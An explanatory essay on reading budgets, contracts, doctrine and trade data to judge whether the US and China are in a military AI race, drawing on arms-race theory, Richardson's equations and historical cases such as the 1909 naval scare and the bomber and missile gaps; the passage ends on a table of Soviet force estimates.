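# Reading Procurement Signals to Detect an AI Capability Race

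## What a capability race is and how military purchases leave traces

Military procurement means deciding what armed forces need, finding the money and buying it. In most countries it produces many documents, including budget requests, invitations to bid, contracts, manuals and customs forms. Intelligence services, journalists and scholars have long read these for signs that two countries are arming against each other, on the theory that governments may hide or exaggerate their weapons but still have to pay for them. The same method is now being applied to artificial intelligence (AI), which the United States and China are both putting into their armed forces. American officials in particular describe the two countries as racing. Whether the purchases support that description depends on what counts as a race and which purchases an outsider can see.

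### Rivals, speed and reaction

The classic definition of an arms race comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958), which described "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fear. The increase can be in numbers or in quality, but it is a race only if each side arms because the other does. A state may also build weapons to help an industry, to reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs them whatever anyone else does. The US Navy grew through the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without reference to any other power, so Huntington left it out of his list of thirteen races, which runs from the Anglo-French naval contest of 1840 to the Soviet-American nuclear one. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise describes the older theories of arms races as theories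 of action and reaction.

Later scholars added a criterion for how fast military spending grows. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which looks for abnormal growth in both rivals' military spending at the same time. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal; in a race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. A budget growing at 5 percent takes about fourteen years to double, while one growing at 20 percent takes less than four. On this view, replacing old equipment with new technology is modernization, which alone is not a race, even if the state has a particular competitor in mind.

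Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race, citing an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. That estimate is now out of date, and it was not quite the right measure because Wallace's test concerns growth. A small share of a budget can grow very fast, so two countries could race hard for one capability while their total defence spending barely changed.

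Rivalry alone does not make an arms race either. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were not in an arms race merely because they saw each other as the main adversary, studied each other's weapons almost desperately and watched the military balance carefully. Gray did think they were in a race, but a strange one in which Soviet programs followed five-year plans and their own inertia, and responded much more to the overall level of American effort than to particular American weapons. If that is right, an analyst who looks for a matching Chinese purchase after each American one may miss a reaction that comes years later and in a different part of the budget.

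A *capability race* exists when two or more rivals speed up their pursuit of a capability in response to each other's actions. It has the same elements as an arms race, except that the capability need not be a weapon.

### Three things people call "the AI race"

Companies compete to build the best models. This contest is the easiest to see and by far the most expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Much of the American effort aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, while Chinese firms focus more on efficiency, wide adoption and uses in cars, phones and robots. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington policy institute, sees AI competition as mostly a business contest in which revenue and market share are the best measures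 of success.

Armed forces are also adopting AI. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many data feeds on one map and helps American staffs find and strike targets. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described adoption itself as "a race".

Another idea is that governments themselves are pushing for the most advanced AI because whoever gets it first will dominate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace how this idea took hold in Washington, where in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program to reach AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. *The three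 main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter view that a race needs two competitors trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races, adding the spread of AI through the economy, the contest to supply other countries' AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety. They think the United States may lead narrowly in innovation while its agencies struggle to get the latest models. If so, a country can be ahead in one race and behind in another at the same time.

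So evidence for one of these contests is not evidence for the others. A company's data centre shows that the company expects customers. When a Chinese brigade buys a targeting tool built on a freely downloadable model, the purchase shows that the brigade wants targeting tools, but it isn't evidence about whether Beijing is trying to build superintelligence. The spending also differs greatly in scale. The most the Pentagon could have spent on Maven over five years, under the limit it set in 2025, is about 0.2 percent of what those four companies announced for a single year. The contests can still affect each other. Hegseth ordered that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of public release, which would quickly turn company progress into military capability. To detect this, an analyst would need evidence that the forces had received a model, because its public release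 doesn't show that they have.

### One tool's paper trail

Suppose a US Army command wants software that sifts drone video, picks out likely targets and suggests which unit should strike them. The tool, its dates and its prices are imaginary, but the steps are the usual ones for an unclassified American purchase.

In spring 2027 an officer publishes a concept paper in a military journal. Planners like the idea and ask for $15 million to build a prototype in fiscal year 2029, which begins in October 2028. Outsiders first learn of the planned spending in early 2028, when the president sends Congress a budget request whose supporting documents list the project as a *budget line*, a separately named sum. Congress grants $12 million. This *appropriation*, the money the legislature provides by law, can differ a good deal from the request.

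In January 2029 the Army publishes a *tender*, or request for proposals, describing what the software must do. A tender can be the most revealing technical document in the sequence, but it shows what the buyer wants, not what it will get. In June an *award notice* names the winning company and a value of up to $200 million over five years. This is the *contract ceiling*, the most the Army could spend under the contract. The Army's first order is for $10 million. Only that sum is an *obligation*, money the government has legally committed to pay, so a headline about a $200 million AI contract would overstate the commitment twentyfold.

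Maven is a real example of this gap. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract in May 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, with officials citing future demand. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.) The higher ceiling allows the Pentagon to spend about $800 million more, but it doesn't show how much of that the Pentagon has committed.

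Fielding comes next, and for software it can mean little more than an administrator opening accounts, which may leave nothing to photograph. When the Maven contract began, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that it would bring the system to thousands of users at five commands. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using it, according to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands a month later. Outsiders have these facts because officials chose to share them. *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported that the Pentagon, citing operational security, declined to comment on how a change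 in the program's status might affect its use.

If the imaginary tool does well, the Army may make it a *program of record*, an acquisition with approved requirements and its own planned funding over several years. For Maven, this status was to bring a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the services do not really start on matters such as doctrine and training until they see that something is a program of record. The Army might therefore not write the tool into its manuals or build large exercises around it until the early 2030s.

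The table gives typical delays for an unclassified American program. Secrecy can lengthen any of them to never.

| Stage | Public record | Who can see it | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper | Journal article or command study | Anyone, if the command publishes it | Weeks |
| Research money | Budget request, then spending law | Anyone | A year or more after planners choose the project |
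| Tender | Notice on a government contracting site | Anyone, or only invited firms | None |
| Award | Contract announcement | Anyone, for large contracts | Days |
| Obligation | Entry in federal contract data | Anyone who can search the data | About three months |
| Fielding | Officials' statements, press photographs | Whoever officials choose to tell | Months |
| Doctrine | Manual | Anyone, unless the service restricts it | Often years after first use |
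| Exercise | Press release, imagery | The public, allies, watching rivals | Days |

The stages need not run in this order. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that the Maven Smart System become a program of record by the end of that September. Troops had already used it in live-fire exercises and in real conflicts, and it was running in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). An analyst waiting for the formal program would have been years late. Analysts who count new programs of record as a sign of acceleration could also easily count Maven twice, because Palantir announced in 2024 that Maven had become a program of record at another agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, in 2023. When DefenseScoop asked how the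 two transitions differed, the Pentagon would not explain.

### Five families of indicator

An *indicator* is something observable that is more likely under one explanation than under another. A military purchase leaves five kinds of traces.

Budget lines show what a government plans to pay for, and tenders, awards and obligations show what happened to those plans. Programs of record show which projects an armed force intends to keep. Doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, shows whether the force has worked out what a new tool is for, and exercises show whether its units can use it. Trade data instead record inputs, such as the chips and servers that train and run AI models. These often cross a border, and customs may log them long before any military contract appears, or even if none ever does.

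None of the five families works equally well everywhere. China publishes far less detail about its defence budget than the United States does, so outsiders studying its armed forces rely more on tenders and awards. Several of the families are weaker for software, because an army can copy or update it without a new purchase. An American command can also pay for a software subscription from its *operations and maintenance account*, the money for running the forces. If the imaginary tool had been bought that way, it would never have had a research line in the budget.

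### Why a purchase counts for more than a speech

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports President Trump's remark, at a July 2025 event called "Winning the AI Race", that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. A president could easily say this whether he had ordered an all-out effort or had ordered nothing and wanted to encourage investors, so the remark does little to show which is true.

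The $10 million order is different, since the Army can no longer spend that money on ammunition. A government with no interest in the tool would be less likely to place the order, so the order is evidence of interest. Social scientists call this kind of act a costly signal. Scharre applies the idea to safety, suggesting that money spent on testing AI systems may convince other countries of good intentions better than statements do.

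By this standard, the traces differ a lot in weight. A concept paper takes an officer's time. A contract ceiling commits no money until someone places an order under it, while a program of record ties up years of planned funding. Exercises use up troops, fuel and training days, but under Hegseth's strategy, those that do not meaningfully include AI risk a review of their resources. AI in an American exercise held since then is weaker evidence that the commander believed in it, because the commander may have included it to avoid a review.

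Spending can also show that a government is not bluffing, but it is much weaker evidence of motive. The Pentagon plainly wants Maven. Probasco thinks the system is growing because its users like it, while Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, points to the ties between Palantir's leadership and the Trump administration. Either could be true without a Chinese program, just as Huntington's shipbuilders could expand a navy without a rival. An analyst who wants to show that a government is reacting to a rival also needs to know what the rival did, when the government learned of it, and what the government had already planned to buy.

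## Framing the question so that evidence can answer it

Suppose American and Chinese military spending on AI both double within three years. A capability race could cause that, but so could several other things, and an analyst who asks only whether there is a race will tend to treat every new contract as evidence of one. It helps to write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts first, and then look for purchases where those predictions differ.

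### Four explanations for the same purchases

In a *reactive race*, each government buys more AI, or buys it sooner, because of what the other does. In *parallel modernization*, both armed forces replace old equipment and paperwork with better technology, and each would do so even if the other did not. In a *commercial boom*, companies make cheaper and more capable products, and armed forces buy them at the same time as banks and hospitals do. In a *one-sided build-up*, one government speeds up, perhaps for a war it is planning, while the other keeps to its existing plans.

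| Explanation | Pace | Timing | What they buy | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive race | Both sides go faster than they had planned | Jumps follow news of the rival's moves, after a planning delay | Matches for the rival's systems, or counters to them | Other weapons, testing time, eventually civilian spending |
| Parallel modernization | Steady, near the usual rate of replacement | Follows budget cycles and the age of old equipment | General upgrades in logistics, maintenance and staff work | Mainly the old systems |
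| Commercial boom | Rises and falls with the industry, in neutral countries too | Follows product releases and price cuts | Whatever companies already sell to civilians | Very little |
| One-sided build-up | Only one side speeds up | Follows that side's own plans or a change of leader | Tools for a particular campaign | A lot, but on one side only |

If a military gives up something it values to pay for AI, such as a US Navy destroyer, that is good evidence that it is doing more than buying a cheap and useful product of the commercial boom. But a government preparing for war on its own initiative would make the same cuts as one in a race, so the analyst has to look at the other country to tell the two apart. RAND's *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth*, which covers five great powers, considers three motives for raising military spending: ambition, fear and legitimacy. Fear fits a reactive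 race best, because an ambitious government may arm against neighbours who have done nothing.

More than one explanation can also be true at once. The Pentagon might buy chatbots for its offices because everyone is buying them, and buy software for finding Chinese ships in response to China. A one-sided build-up becomes a race once the other government notices and responds, so the first years of a race may look one-sided. Usually the analyst can hope to learn which items each explanation applies to and how much of an increase it accounts for.

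### Richardson's equations

The standard mathematical model of a reactive race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist whose *Arms and Insecurity* appeared in 1960. Let x be one country's level of arms, measured here as billions of dollars of military AI spending a year, and let y be its rival's. Then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is how fast the first country's spending is changing. The term ky is its reaction to the rival. The more the rival spends, the faster the first country raises its own spending, and k is the strength of that response. The term −ax is fatigue, meaning that high spending becomes harder to increase because of its cost and opposition at home. The last term, g, is grievance, a constant push whatever the rival spends. The second equation describes the rival in the same way, with l, b and h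 in place of k, a and g. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) also gives a version in yearly steps, which is easy to work by hand.

Two identical hypothetical countries each spend $5 billion and have a grievance term of 2, a reaction of 0.2 and a fatigue of 0.4. In the first year each country's spending changes by 0.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 + 2 = 1, so it rises to $6 billion. The next rise is $0.8 billion, the one after that is $0.64 billion, and spending levels off at $10 billion. If both reactions are 0.5 instead and everything else stays the same, the first rise is $2.5 billion, the second is $2.75 billion, and the rises keep growing.

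| Year | Reactions of 0.2 (settles) | Reactions of 0.5 (runs away) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 1 | $6.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 2 | $6.8 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 3 | $7.4 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 5 | $8.4 billion | $20.3 billion |
| 10 | $9.5 billion | $44.8 billion |

Spending runs away when kl, the product of the two reactions, is greater than ab, the product of the two fatigues. In the settling case kl is 0.04 and ab is 0.16, while in the runaway case kl is 0.25. Because only the products matter, spending can still settle when one country reacts strongly, if the other barely reacts. The settling case is also a race, because the countries still react to each other.

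If neither country reacts to the other, k and l are zero. With the fatigues also halved to 0.2, each country's spending rises by 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 in the first year, then by 0.8 and 0.64 in the next two. Both countries follow exactly the same path as in the settling case, so an analyst with perfect spending figures for both could not tell from those figures whether they were reacting to each other.

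An unplanned jump in one country's spending can be more useful to an analyst than a decade of smooth growth in both countries. Suppose one country's legislature unexpectedly adds $2 billion in a single year. If the other country's reaction is 0.2, its spending a year later will be $0.4 billion higher than it would have been. If it does not react, the increase will not affect its spending.

### Why two rising lines prove little

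This is harder with real data, because a standard regression can report a strong relationship between two unrelated series that both drift upward. Dunne and colleagues point out that adding more years of data does not fix the problem, because the estimate never converges on a true value.

The two countries may also be responding to the same outside event. If a company releases a much better model in March and both armed forces buy tools built on similar models by December, their spending will rise together without either reacting to the other. Economic growth can have the same effect. Barnum, Fariss, Markowitz and Morales (2025) find in *Measuring Arms* that military spending is more closely correlated with economic surplus now than at any time in the past two hundred years. Two countries that are both getting richer will therefore tend to raise military spending at the same time.

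Dunne and colleagues tested whether the military spending of 136 countries between 1988 and 2003 responded to other countries' spending. Rivals' spending, as they measured it, had a small effect that they could not distinguish from zero. Spending by a country's wider "security web", mostly its neighbours and regional powers, had a clear positive effect. They suggest that countries may be keeping up with their neighbours' latest equipment whether or not they feel threatened. If military AI spreads like this, American and Chinese purchases will rise together, and so will those of many countries with no part in the rivalry. Analysts can compare American and Chinese purchases with those of the uninvolved countries, since only growth beyond theirs might be a reaction to the rival.

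Failing to find a reaction in the statistics, though, is not strong evidence that there is none. According to Dunne and colleagues, researchers have had limited success in finding clear evidence of arms races, and even for the Cold War superpowers the results are ambiguous and depend on how the equations are set up. India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs with consistent evidence of a Richardson-style race, but even that disappeared when Ido Oren accounted for the two countries' hostility to each other in a 1994 analysis. Numerous studies of Greece and Turkey have found no clear race. Since decades of Cold War budgets gave ambiguous results, the same method probably won't settle the question with a few years of patchy AI figures.

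Some of the difficulty comes from the arms race model itself. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that the strength of reaction is unlikely to stay constant over time, and that researchers can't study two countries apart from their wider strategic setting. They also warn that the field concentrates on races in which both sides build up quantities of arms, because those are easier to estimate, although uneven contests in quality may matter more. Sheikh and Aslam (2015), in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?*, note that the model also assumes each country acts as a single unit and there is only one kind of weapon. Both assumptions fit AI badly, because an American command can buy a targeting tool without asking another command, and a dollar spent on a translation program is not equivalent to a dollar spent on a drone that picks its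 own targets.

### Lags and purchases aimed at one rival

Greece and the Ottoman Empire were fairly clearly reacting to each other when they ordered battleships before the First World War. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou recount that the Greek navy's victory in the First Balkan War led the Ottoman government to seek two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. After the Ottomans signed the contracts, Greece ordered battleships too. The Greek ships were due later than the Ottoman ones, and Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos and Ioannis Metaxas, the head of the general staff, seriously considered going to war before the balance shifted. Britain seized the Ottoman ships when the First World War began.

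The order of events fits a reaction, and the leaders' discussions show the motive. The kind of ship also helps identify the rival. Greece had another rival in Bulgaria, but Nioutsikos and colleagues note that in the years just before these orders, its largest warships were strategically useful only against the Ottomans. A similar rise in spending on rifles would have been much weaker evidence of which rival Greece had in mind.

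For AI, the nearest equivalent is software built for one opponent. A tool trained to recognize Chinese landing ships in satellite images has an obvious target, unlike an assistant that fills in supply forms. Even the ship-recognition tool is only weak evidence of an AI race, since the United States may want it because China has built more landing ships, not because of China's AI. Stronger evidence would be an order for something useful only against an opponent with AI, such as decoys that fool image-recognition software, soon after the buyer learned that its rival had fielded such software.

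Similar purchases alone do not show that two countries are racing. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) asked whether India's and Pakistan's tests of nuclear-capable missiles of similar types and ranges indicated an arms race or some other dynamic. Two armies that buy similar drones may be copying each other, or may both be copying a third army that used them successfully.

To use the lag between a rival's move and a purchase as evidence, the analyst has to date the decision to buy, which may come long before the funding. In the earlier example of the imaginary targeting tool, planners chose the project more than a year before it appeared in a public budget. A Chinese system that became known in between could not have prompted that choice, even though it would predate the project in the public record. A software subscription paid for from operating funds might follow a rival's announcement within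 weeks, so a two-year delay that is plausible for the targeting tool would be suspiciously long for a subscription.

Governments also act on what they expect. If American officials believe that China will field a system in 2029, they may order a counter to it in 2027, before the system is fielded. A dated intelligence assessment or a planner's testimony would then be more useful than another year of spending data. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) includes expectations among the difficulties in estimating arms race models.

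### Thresholds for calling something a race

Quantitative researchers have mostly set aside the problem of motive and used rules about growth, such as Wallace's 10 percent threshold. Michael Horn's 1987 dissertation used a two-part rule. A country's military spending must grow faster in the years before a dispute than it did on average over the whole study period (1816 to 1980). Growth must also be faster in the second half of the pre-dispute years than in the first, which is meant to capture acceleration.

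Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, looked for arms races between pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993. peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, a data file for a statistics program, lists the 71 they found. According to Steven Miller's documentation for a newer dataset, *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, they counted a race when both rivals raised military spending or personnel by at least 8 percent a year for at least three years, and historical evidence largely supported the view that they were arming against each other.

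Miller's changes to the list show how much judgement goes into applying such a rule. Miller removes China and Japan, which the original counts as racing from 1940 to 1944, when they were already at war. Miller also removes Somalia and Ethiopia in the 1970s, because the data show only one year of Somali mobilization. The choice of measure matters even more. Wallace found an arms race before 28 of 99 disputes, whereas Paul Diehl, who could not replicate Wallace's measure, found one before 13 of 86.

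Both kinds of rule can give wrong results for the made-up countries above. In the settling case, spending grows by 20, 13 and 9 percent in the first three years, which is enough to pass the 8 percent test. It grows by the same amounts when neither country is reacting, so only the historical evidence could keep the case without a reaction off the list. Horn's acceleration test would miss the runaway case, where the race never stops, because the yearly rises get larger in dollars but the growth rate falls from 50 percent in the first year to about 25 percent in the fourth.

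Nioutsikos and colleagues try to improve on a fixed threshold by comparing each country's spending growth with its own average. They argue that intense rivalry raises what a state considers normal spending, so they calculate a separate average for each period of the rivalry. If both countries exceed their averages in most years of a three-year block, the block counts as a mutual military build-up. They call it an arms race only if there is also evidence that the two states were competing with each other, and they don't think numbers alone are enough to show this. Their caution seems right, given that some earlier researchers found no mutual build-ups at any point in Greece's rivalry with the Ottoman Empire and then Turkey, even when both sides were ordering dreadnoughts.

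To apply any of these rules to AI, an analyst would need yearly, inflation-adjusted figures for both countries, with the same definition of AI throughout. The 8 percent rule needs at least four years of spending to produce three growth rates. The rules of Horn and of Nioutsikos and colleagues need a longer record to establish what is normal, and such a record barely exists for military AI. ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending* reports missing values, discrepancies and different methods of calculation even in existing datasets on total military spending.

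Spending on a new technology also starts from almost nothing. An army that spends $20 million on AI one year and $40 million the next has doubled its spending, but it may have bought only a few more licences. An official can produce the same growth by relabelling an existing data project as AI. But if prices fall, an army could get far more capability from a flat budget. A threshold for AI would have to be much higher than 8 percent in the early years, and the analyst would still need to check spending growth against counts of users, systems or computing power.

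### The dispute over the label

Wallace's definition also required the two countries to have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies, and the growth to come from their rivalry rather than from domestic causes. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about their relationship, but thought spending on AI clearly did not qualify. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Including private investment would make the total much larger, but most of that money does not go into weapons, so the larger total would be an odd basis for calling the contest an *arms* race.

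Lewis, writing for CEPA, agrees that AI is not a weapon and objects that nobody knows what to count. Analysts of earlier races could count battleships or missiles, but AI has so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". This is a good reason to settle on predictions before looking at the contracts, but a weaker reason to deny that there is a race, because governments can react to each other's progress even when it is hard to count.

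*Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2024) starts from the causes of arming rather than its size. It applies three models from the international relations scholar Barry Buzan to the United States and China. In the action-reaction model, states arm in response to each other. In the domestic structure model, the pressure to arm comes from inside the state, for example from its companies, military organizations and political leaders. In the technological imperative model, technology keeps advancing and states feel they have to keep up. Shkurti Özdemir finds all three at work but considers the technological imperative the main one, which puts the book closest to parallel modernization and the commercial boom.

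Shkurti Özdemir prefers the term "AI arms competition", arguing that a real race should carry a high chance of war and that neither country wants a war soon. This definition of a race is probably too strict. In one of the datasets in Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), only 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race led to war. That was a much higher rate than for other disputes, but most of the races would not have qualified if war had to be likely.

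Others, such as Nioutsikos and colleagues, would test whether each side is reacting to the other. Richardson's equations, which model such reactions, work the same way for millions of dollars as for billions. Scharre came close to this view in one respect. He thought military use of AI could become an "arms race in speed" in the biologist's sense, with each side automating more decisions because the other might, and neither gaining an advantage. Such a race could be dangerous and still cost very little, so a test based on spending would miss it.

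Given later spending, the claim that military AI spending is too small to matter no longer holds up well. At 10 percent annual growth, Scharre's figure of $5 billion for fiscal year 2020 would reach about $8.9 billion by 2026, in 2020 prices. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even if the American AI budget did grow by 10 percent a year, that alone could not satisfy Wallace's test.

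The commercial boom has strengthened Scharre's and Lewis's argument about private money, but it has also made the distinction between commercial and military AI less useful. Lewis observed that the leading companies were not building weapons, but under Hegseth's 30-day order they can add to military capability without building any. Shkurti Özdemir's emphasis on technology has held up better, although it leaves open whether Washington would have given the same order without a rival in Beijing.

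## What budgets and production counts revealed in earlier arms races

Older arms races left long records, which military AI lacks, and archives that show both what analysts believed and what the other side was building. Before the First World War, British officials tried to forecast the size of the German fleet. In the 1950s, American officials did the same for Soviet bombers and missiles, and for decades they tried to estimate Soviet defence spending. In each case the rival was arming, and the forecasters were mostly wrong about how fast.

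### Germany's dreadnoughts and the scare of 1909

Germany made its naval plans unusually easy to follow. Its Navy Law of 1898 provided for nineteen new battleships and for automatic replacements after 25 years of service. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to thirty-eight, and three more laws followed by 1912. Because these laws set out planned purchases, much as a program of record does today, foreigners could work out roughly how many ships Germany would start each year. The 1908 budget paid for four ships: three battleships and a battle cruiser, which was faster but had thinner armour.

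Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how the British Admiralty monitored German shipbuilding. Its intelligence staff read German laws, parliamentary debates and shipbuilding journals, and the naval attaché in Berlin toured the shipyards. Based on the published timetable, the British expected Germany to have at most 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18.

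In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that two battleships due for ordering the following April already had builders. Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché, confirmed it. Trevor Dawson of the arms company Vickers, who gathered information for the Admiralty, saw a battleship's keel on the slip at a Danzig shipyard weeks before the contract was due. Dawson also reported that Krupp, the main German gunmaker, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, which was used in armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. All the main British arms firms together used about that much in a year. The Admiralty now forecast 17 German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 and thought 21 possible.

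Germany had ten.

The reports of early orders were nevertheless true. Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy secretary, admitted in March 1909 that the navy had promised two contracts months early, supposedly to get a better price. He added that one yard had started early to avoid laying off workers. The British wrongly inferred that ships begun early would also be finished early.

This seemed plausible because the Admiralty had spent years collecting evidence of what German industry could do. In 1906 Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, estimated that six yards could each deliver a large battleship within two years. Guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so officials treated Krupp's output as the limit on battleship production, and Krupp was visibly building huge new workshops. In July 1908 Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that Germany could lay down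 eight or nine battleships a year, compared with the Admiralty's figure of six for Britain.

German yards in fact took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship. Seligmann blames this on a cumbersome procurement system, with hasty design changes and late inspections, and on a monopoly supplier of armour plate that rarely delivered on time. The British files contain little evidence that officials knew of either problem. Officials were right to look for the slowest step in building a battleship, but they concluded that it was making the guns and overlooked the armour.

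In March 1910 Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told Parliament that Germany had thirteen dreadnoughts finished or under construction and was due to start four more in the coming financial year (Hansard 1910). To have seventeen by spring 1912, as forecast, Germany would have had to build the last four in about two years. At the actual pace of 36 to 40 months, a ship begun in April 1910 would be ready between April and August 1913. Even one begun in April 1909 would take until at least April 1912, which helps explain why Germany fell short of the thirteen in its published program.

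Britain had already reacted: it ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908, and in 1909 the government took powers to build eight, four of them only if needed. In a parliamentary question recorded in Hansard (1911), the MP Robert Harcourt said the prime minister had justified those four solely by the possibility that Germany would have seventeen ships rather than thirteen, and asked why Britain had laid them down anyway. McKenna replied that the answer was too long for a parliamentary question.

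Historians disagree about how much the German fleet mattered to British policy overall. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) describes a rival account, in which officials worried more about French and Russian cruisers, which could attack British trade, than about a German fleet that Britain could confine to the North Sea. If so, the Admiralty may have used the German threat to get money. Seligmann's evidence makes that hard to believe for 1909. Senior officers repeated the warnings in private letters, and an internal Admiralty publication still treated the early orders as fact in 1913. McKenna, whom the prime minister had appointed to restrain naval spending, threatened to resign unless the navy got its eight ships. The Admiralty was therefore reacting to Germany, but the fleet it feared was a forecast that had not materialized.

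### From ten bombers to eight hundred

American analysts had no Soviet equivalent of the Navy Laws to read. At an air show in 1955, Soviet crews probably flew the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least twenty. Those ten were probably all the Bisons the Soviets had built. The Central Intelligence Agency's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts that, because part of any bomber force is always under repair, twenty in the air could mean up to forty in all.

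To turn an aircraft count into a forecast, analysts also needed a production rate. The CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) relied increasingly on how American factories had performed since the Second World War, and tracked new models along an estimated "production acceleration curve". It put Bison production at 2 in 1954, 25 in 1955, 13 in the first quarter of 1956 and 16 in the second, for a total of 56. But evidence that arrived too late for anything but a footnote suggested that the total was no more than about 35, with fewer than ten built in 1956.

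A simple calculation shows how much that footnote mattered. If the Soviets had kept building 16 Bisons a quarter until mid-1960, they would have had 56 + 16 × 16 = 312. If output had instead kept rising by three a quarter, as it seemed to be doing, they would have had 720. Starting from 35 bombers and adding five a quarter gives only 115. The official forecasts drew on more evidence than this calculation, but they were just as sensitive to mistakes about current output.

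The 1956 forecast projected about 90 Bisons and 130 propeller-driven Bears by mid-1957, and about 800 heavy bombers of both types by mid-1960. Shortly before mid-1957, CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put the numbers in service at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The Soviets ultimately built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

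Spy planes provided the first correction to US estimates of Soviet bombers, before there were any spy satellites. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says that U-2s made eight flights over communist countries in June and July 1956, and that their photographs disproved the US Air Force's claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. Forecasts of the Soviet bomber force took much longer to fall. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House, compares two of the yearly estimates. The 1957 estimate still predicted 400 to 600 heavy bombers for 1960, and the 1958 estimate cut this to between 100 and 200.

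Photographs of airfields could show how many bombers the Soviets had, but not how many they wanted. In a March 1956 estimate, reprinted in the same CIA history, analysts admitted that they were relying partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They reasoned that Moscow needed to be able to strike American nuclear forces and that missiles would not be ready in time, so Moscow would build many bombers. But they warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which is roughly what happened.

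According to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the production goal for the B-52 bomber from 17 a month to 20 around the time of the alarm. A year later, he said that intelligence had overrated Soviet production and cut the goal to 15. The American goal rose and fell with the estimate of Soviet output, which is better evidence of a reaction than a rise in both countries' production would be. It isn't perfect evidence, because Wilson also wanted to wait for an improved B-52.

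### A missile force that arrived late

As forecasts of Soviet bomber numbers fell, attention shifted to missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the SS-6, and several weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the resulting fear of a "missile gap" influenced a very close presidential election and set patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War.

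| Date of estimate | Soviet heavy bombers forecast for 1960 | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | About 800 | – |
| 1957 | 400–600 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| 1958 | 100–200 | 500 possible in 1962, perhaps 1961 |
| February 1960 | – | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | – | 10–25 launchers already in place |

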